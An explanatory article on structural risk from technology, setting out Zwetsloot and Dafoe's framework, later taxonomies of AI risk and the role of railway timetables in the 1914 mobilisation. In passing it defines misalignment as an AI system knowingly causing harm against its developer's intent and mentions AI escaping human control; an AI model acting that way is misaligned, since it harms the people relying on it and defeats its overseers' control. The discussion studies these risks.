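# Structural risks of dual-use technologies: how a technology can cause wide harm while working as intended

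## Three ways a technology can cause harm

Structural risk comes from how a technology changes the incentives and environment in which people act, or from how those incentives shape the way people build and use the technology. Most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI), although the article that set out the idea used railways as its main example. Researchers usually explain structural risk by comparing it with two more familiar categories, misuse risk and accident risk.

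### Misuse, accident and a third possibility

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a technology to do harm, most clearly when they mean to. Someone who fakes a recording of a politician's voice to disrupt an election is misusing software that generates speech. The software works well, and the harm comes from what its user wants. People who study misuse therefore often focus on access and motive, asking who can get hold of a dangerous tool, whether researchers should submit sensitive work for review before they publish it, and which penalties would deter offenders.

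Accident risk is the risk that a technology causes harm by behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend. A typical example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits another vehicle. Preventing such accidents is mostly a job for engineers. They can make the system more robust, so that it does not fail badly in circumstances its designers did not foresee, or more interpretable, so that people can follow how the algorithm reaches a decision.

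A technology can also cause harm when nobody misuses it and it works as intended. Suppose that AI makes it cheap to collect, combine and sell data about customers. The companies that do this may mean no harm, and their software may work correctly, yet their customers end up with much less privacy than before. A single company that held back might well lose business to its rivals, and the other companies its customers deal with would still collect and sell their data.

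### The argument of 2019

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that harms of this kind should be taken seriously. Nearly 20 governments had recently adopted national AI plans, and analysts mostly discussed the dangers as either misuse or accidents.

The two authors found that division useful but too narrow. They argued that people who think in terms of misuse or accident tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policymakers then focus on that step too, by writing ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restricting obviously dangerous products and punishing culprits. The chain is often much longer, and its earlier steps offer more places to intervene.

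This rests on a distinction that social scientists draw between agency, which is what a particular person does, and structure, which is the environment and incentives that person faces. Analysts of misuse imagine a malicious individual with other motives or without access to the tool, and analysts of accidents imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both expect such a change in one person to reduce the danger a good deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe started from the assumption that in many situations it would hardly reduce the danger at all. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

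Their example was the role of Europe's railways in the First World War, though they cautioned that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. On one prominent interpretation, the railways' interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation (calling up reservists, equipping them and moving the army to where it will fight), and so contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that many scholars attribute largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty. They used the case only to show how a technology could have far-reaching bad effects even when it works as intended and nobody deliberately misuses it.

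Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote mostly of a structural *perspective*, a way of examining any risk by asking which incentives and conditions make harm likely, whoever the actors are. One can apply it to a car crash or a fraud as easily as to a war, and they offered it as a complement to the other two perspectives. Later authors have treated structural risk as a category, though researchers dispute whether it is a separate kind of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), by a Google DeepMind team that included Dafoe, lists it beside misuse, mistakes and misalignment, which it defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety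 controls would have prevented. This definition is close to the avalanche comparison, and it gives a test for which harms count as structural. The paper leaves structural risks out of its technical plan on the grounds that they often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address.

The related term "systemic risk" causes some confusion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that arise from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisational practices or the structures of society, and its chapters on them cover the labour market and human autonomy. This meaning is close to that of structural risk, but the definition does not mention incentives. The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, tying it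 to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.

### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that technology changes people's incentives, and that existing incentives also affect how people build and use technology.

Their fullest example of a technology changing incentives is nuclear deterrence. States deter a nuclear attack by keeping a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering one. By improving how data is collected and processed, AI might allow a rival to track the missiles, submarines and command systems on which retaliation depends, and perhaps to destroy them. A government that feared this would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only its own safety. AI would then have raised the chance of war, even if the fighting itself involved no AI. They left open how plausible this scenario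 is. They thought several economic harms could come about in a similar way: monopoly, if AI favours big companies; lost jobs, if it makes replacing workers with machines more attractive; and the erosion of privacy.

Existing incentives can also contribute to an event that looks at first like a simple accident or misuse. The article traces Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018 in part to commercial and career pressures on the people who built the car. More and better engineers might have helped, but on this view someone also has to change those pressures. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do so through regulation and legal liability, provided the regulators have the money and the competence. No such authority exists between countries. A government may know that an autonomous weapon could malfunction and still feel that it must field one because its rivals' weapons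 react at machine speed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended that social scientists and historians join the engineers, ethicists and biotechnology experts who were then shaping AI policy. Many social scientists and historians study how climate change, segregation or war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also recommended more thought about shared norms and institutions. These are hard to create because the parties must agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, and they need the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations.

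### Questions to ask of a technology

The article contains a list of questions for spotting structural effects. The authors wrote them with AI in mind, but one can put them to a railway or a missile just as well:

- Does the technology make defensive and offensive actions overlap, so that others find it harder to tell an aggressive actor from a defensive one?
- Does it produce dual-use capabilities that could easily spread?
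- Does it make people less certain of their situation, or more likely to misunderstand one another?
- Does it create new ways for someone to profit at the public's expense?
- Does it open up new trade-offs between the safety of a system and its performance?
- Does it make competition look more like a winner-take-all contest?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave these as examples and did not claim the list was complete. Several of the questions rest on concepts that lawyers, economists and scholars of international politics had used for decades.

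### Dual use

The term "dual-use technology" has a legal sense, which concerns military use, and a looser everyday one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which governs exports, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition also covers anything that could help someone design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

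Exporters need official authorisation to send listed items out of the EU. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the list, and many of the headings sound ordinary, such as electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors and lasers, and navigation. An unlisted item can also need authorisation, for instance if the authorities have told the exporter that the buyer may intend it for a chemical weapon, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Officials cannot decide such cases by inspecting the goods alone, because the same laser might go to a hospital or to a weapons laboratory. Exporters therefore have to supply complete information about the end-user, the destination country and the intended use.

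In the everyday sense, a dual-use technology is one that can be used for benefit or harm, whether or not it has a military use. Bengio and colleagues define dual-use science as research and technology that people can apply for beneficial purposes, such as healthcare or energy, but could also misuse to cause harm. A method for altering viruses would qualify because a terrorist might misuse it.

### Externalities, collective action and the security dilemma

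An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and that the actor has no reason to count. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the traditional example of pollution. A factory owner weighs the direct cost of production against the profit but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the tourist trade that the smoke drives away. The factory therefore produces more than it would if the owner bore the whole cost. Externalities can also be good. A company that pays for research adds to knowledge from which others profit, and because it does not collect those profits, it has too little reason to do the research.

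In a collective action problem, each actor does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Fishing crews that share a stock of fish face this problem if each gains from a bigger catch but all lose when the stock collapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates such cases from coordination problems, in which people want the same thing and only lack information. If two friends agree to meet at "the cathedral" but go to different churches, a phone call would solve their problem. Talking alone would not solve the fishing crews' problem, because each crew would still have a reason to take more fish.

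A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except criminals. States can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies, so it threatened them whatever Britain intended.

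Jervis also reprinted part of a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson was considering whether Britain should extend a line to Seistan, which Russia might also reach by rail. He reasoned that a railway there would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia did, although both lines would run to the same place. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. That would still be much better for Britain than letting Russia alone build, so on balance the argument favoured building. Jervis remarked that Nicholson never mentioned that neither side might build. By Nicholson's own reasoning, that would have left Britain as secure as if both had built,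 and saved the money.

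## Whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk

Set out in steps, the argument of Zwetsloot and Dafoe runs as follows:

1. A technology can work as designed, in the hands of people who mean no harm, and still change what people, firms or states have reason to do.
2. The new incentives can push even competent and well-meaning people into costly or risky choices.
3. In many such situations, changing the behaviour of one actor would leave the level of risk nearly the same.
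4. Measures aimed at one actor will therefore do little in those situations.
5. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk has to change the incentives, usually for many actors at once.

One good example is enough to establish each of the first two steps. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) use fossil fuels in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Burning coal and oil changes the climate, even though the engines work as their makers intended and hardly anyone burns fuel in order to warm the planet.

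The third step is the most important. It is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. By this test, a risk is structural to the extent that changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk nearly unchanged.

The fourth step needs a qualification, because a single court case can both punish a culprit and change the incentives of a whole industry. Fining one company achieves little if a rival takes over its customers and carries on in the same way, but the rival may instead read about the fine and change its conduct.

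### What the test sorts well

A risk is not structural if one change would remove most of it. If one fraudster is cloning voices to rob pensioners, an arrest stops the robberies. If a car's software misreads the road, correcting the software stops the crashes caused by that error. The risk from the trade in personal data is structural, because a company that stops selling its customers' data leaves them almost as exposed as before. Climate change is also structural, since one driver who gives up a car makes no measurable difference to the temperature.

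The test also allows a risk to be partly structural, depending on how much of it would remain after the change. That makes the test useful to a regulator choosing between prosecuting one firm and rewriting the rules for an industry.

### Where the answers are unclear

The result of the counterfactual test depends heavily on the number of actors. Suppose, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy, that each skier who crosses the slope has an independent one-in-ten chance of setting off an avalanche. With two skiers, the chance of an avalanche is 19%, and it falls to 10% if one stays home. With fifty skiers, the chance is 99.5%, and it falls only to 99.4% if one stays home. By this test, the risk is structural with fifty skiers and much less so with two, although the slope is equally steep.

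This matters because some of the best-known examples involve very few actors. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, much of the danger might disappear if either government resolved never to escalate first, so the example does badly on the test.

One way out is to vary the person instead of the behaviour, and ask whether another competent and well-meaning government would have acted differently in the same position. If fear for its missiles would drive almost any government to the same choice, the situation explains the choice even with only two players. Clarke and Whittlestone lean towards this version when they define structural factors as incentives that make actors, "even competent and well-intentioned ones", more likely to do something harmful. The definition in Shah and colleagues' introduction refers to changing one person's behaviour, which is the first version. The two versions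 lead to the same conclusion about the data trade but can lead to different conclusions about a standoff between two powers. The second is harder to apply because it requires evidence of what other people would have done. For the outbreak of war in 1914, historians have to piece that together from what the decision-makers wrote and said.

A single dominant actor raises a different difficulty. Suppose one company runs the social network that most of a country uses, and its software promotes extreme posts because they hold people's attention. The software works as designed, and nobody at the company wants a polarised country. The company could remove most of the harm by changing its policy, so the risk fails the first version of the test, but it is not clearly misuse or an accident either. It might pass the second version if any other managers would have felt the same pressure from advertisers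 and shareholders.

Whether a risk counts as structural also depends on what counts as one actor. Investigators of the Uber crash found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Replacing one engineer might not have helped, since a colleague under the same pressure might well have made the same decision, but if Uber is counted as the actor, a change in its policy would have prevented the crash.

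*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies may drift towards failure through their internal dynamics, without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety procedure. A single employee may be unable to stop this drift, but the company as a whole perhaps could. Whether the risk counts as structural then depends on whether one is advising the employee, the board or the government.

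Side effects that people know about and accept are hard to classify for another reason. A factory owner may know that the smoke makes the neighbours ill, but the risk is structural only if rivals would otherwise burn the same coal in the same valley. The owner's knowledge does not affect this classification, though it would matter a great deal in court.

A risk can pass the test even when everyone involved is malicious. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagined that people could release the energy of a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. A few of the world's billions of people would do it. Stopping any one of them would barely reduce the danger, yet each explosion would clearly be misuse.

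The test therefore measures how replaceable an actor is. This is useful for deciding where to intervene, but it cannot by itself distinguish a third kind of risk from the other two. That requires at least one more condition, such as that nobody intends the harm.

### A category or a perspective

Many writers have nevertheless used structural risk as a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks as things organisations need to manage, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the third. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, complain that the usual division into misuse and accidents neglects structural risks. They add that structural risks can also shape the other two, which makes the three hard to separate.

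Clarke, who was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Whittlestone wrote their essay because they had become confused about the boundaries of structural risk. They drew most of their points from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They concluded that structure is primarily a perspective that can be applied to any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of the risk from AI is "structural", or how much priority to give to "structural risk" as such. They suggested asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

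Risk cannot be divided into proportions by cause in this way, because a single harm can depend entirely on each of several causes. Suppose that removing either an engineer's bad decision or the commercial pressure behind it would have prevented a death. One could then attribute the whole risk to the decision and the whole risk to the pressure, and the shares would add up to 200%.

Clarke and Whittlestone accepted that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they admitted that its boundaries were vague. Clarke and Whittlestone also proposed two groups of risks, which follow the two directions of influence in the original article and overlap with accidents and misuse.

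They called the first group "AI risks with structural causes". One example is the Uber crash. Another is the spread of powerful language models, which researchers publish because it builds their reputation and other people then use to produce misinformation. A third is a future in which firms and armies hand over more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive. Only the third can happen without malice or incompetence.

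The second group consists of "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as the nuclear escalation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. Similarly, if AI speeds up biotechnology research, someone may use the results to do great damage. Clarke and Whittlestone also put surveillance and monopoly in this group, and suggested that a flood of AI-generated misinformation could make it harder for societies to respond together to a global crisis.

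The grouping helps people decide how to respond to a risk. For the first group, they can look for whatever is distorting decisions about AI, such as a race to publish. For the second, the best remedy may lie outside AI, such as making nuclear forces harder to find or tightening the rules for laboratories.

Clarke later became less sure that the extra category was worth having. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that things can go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of them. One could call a risk misuse if it comes mostly from bad intent, an accident if mostly from incompetence, and structural if mostly from incentives, but he thought it unclear what "mostly" meant and found sorting risks this way rather confusing. He still wanted people to take incentives into account.

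Treating structure as a perspective seems to fit the examples better, since nearly all of them mix incentives with someone's carelessness or ill will. It also makes it easier to see when one measure would reduce several risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that slowing a competitive race between AI developers would probably reduce both the risk that people misuse very capable AI and the risk that such AI escapes human control. An analyst who listed the race as a separate risk might miss both gains. The drawback is that governments and companies assign budgets and responsibilities by category, so if everyone is supposed to adopt a perspective, it can easily happen that no one is responsible for it.

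### The objection to "accident"

Krueger, an AI researcher, objected to the older division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), which is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He expected companies to deploy AI negligently and disregard the harm to others, as he would with any unregulated technology that has large externalities. If that ended in disaster, he argued, calling it an "accident" would excuse people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did know. He thought "misuse" would be just as misleading because it suggests that someone intended the disaster. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept a little more risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

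Krueger also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's essay in the same post, although they had advised against this kind of statement about proportions.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper, replied under Krueger's post that the words had the opposite connotations for him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounded as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. He agreed that "accident" suggests blamelessness in situations that have nothing to do with releasing a product. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that relying on "accident" leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

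Engineers use the word "accident" in a way that supports Shah. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) says that in systems safety, the study of how whole systems fail, an accident is an unwanted outcome and a hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to one. Neither term implies that anyone in particular was at fault. But one commenter pointed out that road safety specialists are moving away from "accident" because it seems to excuse the driver. Much of this disagreement is about what a word suggests to different readers, and evidence about AI will not resolve it.

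There was more agreement that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover every risk. Krueger explained in an addition to the post that he objected mainly to treating them as if they did. He thought the two-way split had probably been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential research agenda that defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the word "accident" at length but accepted that the two terms leave a gap. He imagined a war in which both sides use very capable AI and the fighting wipes out humanity. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse, because the AI on each side does what its generals want and neither side has to be a "bad actor".

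A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's essay suggested borrowing a finer scale from the law, and Krueger illustrated his post with a similar one, adapted from a slide by Henry Ashton. It has five grades:

- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm. This is roughly what people mean by misuse.
- **Oblique intent:** the person wanted something else but knew that the harm would follow.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew that the harm might follow.
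- **Negligence:** the person did not know of the danger but should have.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

The scale covers known side effects, which the counterfactual test does not. A factory owner who knows that the smoke is making people ill falls into the second grade, with or without rivals. The engineers who switched off Uber's brake were probably reckless or negligent, depending on what they understood at the time.

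However, the scale measures only what one person knew and wanted. If a company is reckless in a market where any competitor would have been just as reckless, it deserves blame, but replacing it would change little. Someone investigating a disaster will usually want the legal scale for judging blame and the counterfactual test for preventing harm.

### Other ways of dividing the risks

Bostrom, writing about technology in general, called a world vulnerable if there is some level of technological development at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated by default. The bomb made of metal and glass is his example of a technology that puts mass destruction within almost anyone's reach. Two other types of vulnerability depend on incentives. In Type 2a, "safe first strike", a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have a reason to do so, for instance because whoever strikes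 first gains a decisive advantage. In Type 2b, "worse global warming", many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilisation.

This typology deals with the problem of numbers better than the counterfactual test does. A standoff between two powers and the pollution of a billion households both result from incentives, but a single decision can be decisive in the standoff and hardly ever is in the pollution. The remedies also differ, because two governments can negotiate directly, unlike a billion households. However, the typology's threshold is so high that it excludes lost privacy, monopoly and even quite large wars, because civilisation would survive them.

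The economist Robin Hanson made a broader criticism in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He acknowledged that Bostrom had not claimed that our world is vulnerable, but worried that extreme and very unlikely scenarios are a poor guide to policy. He also doubted that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, and had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend. That criticism applies more to the imaginary bomb than to the two incentive types.

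*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adopts Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups and adds a third. In the 2025 revision, "antecedent structural causes" are pressures that exist before the AI causes harm, such as a commercial or geopolitical race that leads a developer to release a model before testing it thoroughly. With "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first. Kilian's main example is the software that selects posts on social media, which many people believe has made politics more polarised. The new group, "deleterious feedback loops", covers cases in which two problems make each other worse. For instance, if two states distrust each other's autonomous weapons, each may automate further, which deepens the distrust.

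The loops are a useful addition because an arms race does not fit well into a scheme where influence runs in only one direction. They also undermine the other two groups, and Kilian admits that deciding which came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". The framework is so broad that his examples of system causes include using AI to design a biological weapon, which most other writers would call misuse. He may be right that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, but then calling a risk structural does little to distinguish it from the rest. His proposals for mapping and simulating these interactions are a research plan and do not yet show how strong any of the loops are.

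The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower scheme that ties "systemic" risks to the wide deployment of AI, which gives researchers something to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence, from before December 2025, shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

The drawback is that the list of risks omits competition. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the pace of development can pressure companies to put speed before safety, but they treat this as an obstacle to managing risk. Erosion of privacy, a standard example of a structural harm, has no chapter either. The 2025 edition covered privacy, but the 2026 edition has a narrower scope, limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

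*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people (misuse), the AI system (misalignment) or the interaction of many parts of society (systemic risks). It lists races between developers separately as "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, corporate indifference and failures to act collectively, because these can make every other risk more likely or more severe. In effect, it treats incentives as a perspective on other risks and the social consequences of AI as a category of risk. This works well for a race that leads to a careless release, but less well for the trade in personal data, where competition produces the harm directly instead of amplifying another danger. Grey and Segerie accept that their categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many did not fit cleanly into any one category.

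Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind grouped risks by the kind of remedy that might work. They state that their four areas are "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave some things out. Their paper defines structural risk in two ways. The introduction uses the counterfactual test. A later chapter defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause extends over a long enough period that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract it.

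The second definition excludes Bostrom's home-made bombs, which is an improvement. The condition about time is more doubtful. AI may take years to make nuclear forces easier to find, but the crisis in which this matters could be over in days, and it is unclear which period counts. The chapter's examples also vary widely, from AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, to the gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, to the ethical questions that would arise if AI systems were conscious. Some of these have little to do with incentives. All of them are unlikely to be solved by a single technical fix, so for an AI developer the category is partly a list of problems that other people would have to solve.

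Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan, but they expect better alignment techniques to help governments regulate what AI systems do, and they call for common standards so that competition does not weaken safety. They also leave out "mistakes", in which an AI system causes harm without knowing it, because they think ordinary safety engineering can mostly deal with them. They consider a catastrophic mistake most plausible in two settings. One is the military, where competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the danger. Their plan would exclude such a disaster both as a mistake and as a structural risk.

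## How railway timetables shaped mobilisation in 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example depends on how European armies went to war in 1914. In peacetime, Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary kept only part of their armies in barracks. The rest were reservists, men who had finished their compulsory service and gone back to farms and factories. Only railways could get these men to the frontier within a couple of weeks.

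Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary from 1879, and France formed a rival alliance with Russia in the early 1890s. Each country's general staff, the officers who planned for war, therefore had to watch the railways of at least two possible enemies.

### From the barracks to the frontier

Mobilisation began with telegraphed orders. Officials put up notices in the streets, and reservists reported to their depots, collected uniforms and weapons, and joined their units. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, notes that this system let armies multiply their strength in two weeks.

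Meanwhile, railway staff cleared the lines. According to HistoryNet, guards in Russia went out to railheads and bridges, and locomotives near the Polish frontier returned to the interior. Rail companies unloaded civilian freight from boxcars and prepared passenger carriages for soldiers. Sealed orders were waiting in the rail yards of Cologne, Innsbruck, Rouen and many other cities. Governments had also made sure there would be staff to run the trains. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy*, describes a 1912 law that barred Austro-Hungarian transport companies from dismissing or retiring any employee the army did not call up.

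The troops then travelled from the depots to the zone where the army would assemble to fight, a stage planners called the concentration. Staff officers had worked out the timetable long before, and in Germany they replaced the whole deployment plan every April. The schedule had to be strict because a line could carry only so many trains a day, and a train that unloaded late held up all the trains behind it.

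Railway lines could carry far more trains in 1914 than in the war of 1870. The historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in the National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, gives the record in 1870 as eight trains a day on a single track and 12 on a double track. By 1914, a single track could carry 40 trains a day and a double track 60, or one every 24 minutes.

Russian lines were slower, and Paul Ham, in *War by train timetable*, puts them at 14 trains a day on a single track and 32 on a double. Rauchensteiner counts five double-track and four single-track Russian lines to the zones facing Austria-Hungary, with a total of 260 trains a day. Those nine lines would carry 216 trains a day at Ham's rates and 460 at van Creveld's, so Ham's lower rates seem more accurate for Russia.

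Austria-Hungary had two million soldiers to move and could run only 153 trains a day towards the Russian front. Its railway experts calculated that from the fifteenth day of mobilisation its troops there would be at a growing disadvantage. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, decided to assemble the army further back, behind the rivers San and Dniester. This would shorten the train journeys and let the troops stay closer together, but Austria-Hungary would have to give up parts of eastern Galicia, its province on the Russian border, at the start of the war.

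The fifteenth day also mattered to France and Russia, which had agreed to march into Germany on that day. France's army had four million men, including reservists. German planners expected their army to be ready before Russia's, and their whole strategy depended on that lead.

### Why half a mobilisation could be worse than none

A mobilisation timetable let an army assemble quickly but was hard to change. Suppose a government calls up only the troops on its southern frontier, to threaten its southern neighbour without alarming its northern one. The trains going south use locomotives and wagons that the full timetable assigns to the north. If the northern neighbour then mobilises too, full mobilisation cannot start on time, because much of the rolling stock it needs is in the south. The army's staff must either wait for the trains to come back or write a new timetable during the crisis.

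Stopping a full mobilisation halfway might also leave some regiments at the frontier without their guns, horses or food, while the reservists who were supposed to join them sat in depots hundreds of miles away. A country that had not begun to mobilise would at least have its peacetime units and its plan intact.

In July 1914, Russia's government wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, warned the tsar that after a partial mobilisation it would take a long time to restore normal conditions for any further one. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister that general mobilisation "could not be put into operation" once a partial one had begun.

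Russian officers may have exaggerated when they told civilians that partial mobilisation was technically impossible. Van Evera suspects that they had never prepared a plan for it because they thought it would be dangerous to use. It would have left the frontier with Germany open, and they expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary. If he is right, they had a good reason to exaggerate. Van Evera admits that there is little direct evidence of why the plan did not exist.

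### The railway building race

France moved troops by rail as early as the 1850s, in the Crimean War and in Italy. *The Great Train Race* (Mitchell, 1992) cites an 1862 report in which the French engineer Pierre Charié-Marsaines warned that Germany was acquiring the means for an offensive war against France. Prussia defeated Austria within weeks in 1866 and led the other German states against France in 1870. The French mobilisation was slow and chaotic. Soldiers and civilian officials worked at cross purposes, and the rail terminals near the German frontier were in great disorder.

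After the defeat, French politicians considered nationalising the private railway companies but decided against it. Charles de Freycinet, the minister of public works, proposed a compromise in the late 1870s. The state would subsidise secondary lines, supervise the companies more closely and designate a network of nearly 8,000 kilometres that would also, less openly, serve the army. France laid an average of 587 kilometres of track a year from 1868 to 1879 and 1,128 a year from 1880 to 1885. The boom ended after the stock market crash of 1882, and France averaged 666 kilometres a year over the next seven years.

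The Prussian state bought almost all the railways north of the river Main. An association of German railway administrations promoted common technical standards, which the French companies resisted because of the cost.

Military planners sometimes wanted fewer railways. Merchants and manufacturers in France and German-held Alsace lobbied for a line through the Vosges mountains, which separated the two. The French army objected to all nine possible routes because any of them might give a German invasion quick access to the fortress of Épinal. It suggested a tenth, entirely on French soil, and the dispute ended in deadlock. Yet from about 1900 France bought a third of its locomotives from Germany. French factories could not build enough, and the railway companies, which answered to their shareholders, found the German engines good and cheap.

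Between 1870 and 1914, the length of track in Europe nearly tripled, to about 290,000 kilometres. By 1914, according to Ham, 43% of French lines had double track, compared with 38% of German and 27% of Russian lines. These figures are a poor measure of preparation for war, because the same tracks carried coal, grain and passengers.

Russia had the most catching up to do, especially after losing a war to Japan in 1904–05. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, thinks Russia's army reorganisation of 1910 has the best claim to have started the land arms race before the First World War. Russia adopted a territorial system of mobilisation, which brought its army up to wartime strength more quickly. It also moved troops eastwards, away from Germany, and its war plan was cautious and defensive. But officials in Berlin and Vienna paid more attention to the faster mobilisation.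 This is close to the security dilemma that Jervis described, since the reform's architects had wanted an army that could operate in any direction, not one aimed particularly at Germany and Austria-Hungary.

In 1912 Russia adopted a much more aggressive plan, for an immediate invasion of both Germany and Austria-Hungary. The following year it agreed with France on a large railway-building programme in Poland, which was then mostly Russian territory. French loans were to pay for the new lines, which by 1917–18 would allow Russia to carry its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30% faster. In July 1914 the Russian parliament gave final approval to the "Great Programme", which according to Van Evera would have enlarged the peacetime army by 40% over four years.

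Russia's rail network was already under strain. 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* reports that in the second half of 1913 the network failed to ship 6.8% of the mining industry's freight. German leaders worried more about its future expansion. On 7 July 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign office, wrote on 18 July that within a few years Russia would have those railways and would crush Germany by weight of numbers.

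This was an argument for preventive war, a war that a government starts now because it expects the balance of power to turn against it later. Jagow wrote that he did not want such a war, but that Germany should not shirk the conflict if it "should offer itself". The unbuilt lines had therefore begun to influence German policy three or four years before they could carry trains. In 1914 Germany was also planning a less drastic response, which was to build its own trunk railways and fortifications in the east.

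### The German plan and Liège

Germany did not have enough troops to attack France and Russia at the same time. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until the beginning of 1906, and his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, planned to defeat one and then turn on the other. Annika Mombauer compares their plans in a chapter of *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014). Moltke wanted to attack France first because he thought it could hardly fight on for long after losing the first great battles. The Russians could retreat into their vast territory and drag the war out.

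The plan depended on speed. A small force would hold the east while most of the army fought in France, but it could not hold out indefinitely once Russia's much larger forces arrived. The French had fortified their border with Germany, and Moltke estimated that a direct attack there would take three months, which would give Russia far too much time. He meant to go round the fortifications through neutral Belgium.

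Schlieffen had intended to cross the Netherlands as well. Moltke wanted to keep the Dutch neutral, as a "windpipe" through which Germany could trade if its enemies blockaded German ports. As a result, some 600,000 men had to enter Belgium through a gap a few kilometres wide between the German city of Aachen and the Dutch border.

Liège, a vital railway junction ringed by forts, lay just beyond the gap. The Germans needed its bridges and tunnels undamaged, so they had to arrive before the Belgians could destroy them or fortify the ground between the forts. Moltke therefore planned to take the city in a surprise attack at the start of the war, without waiting for the reservists.

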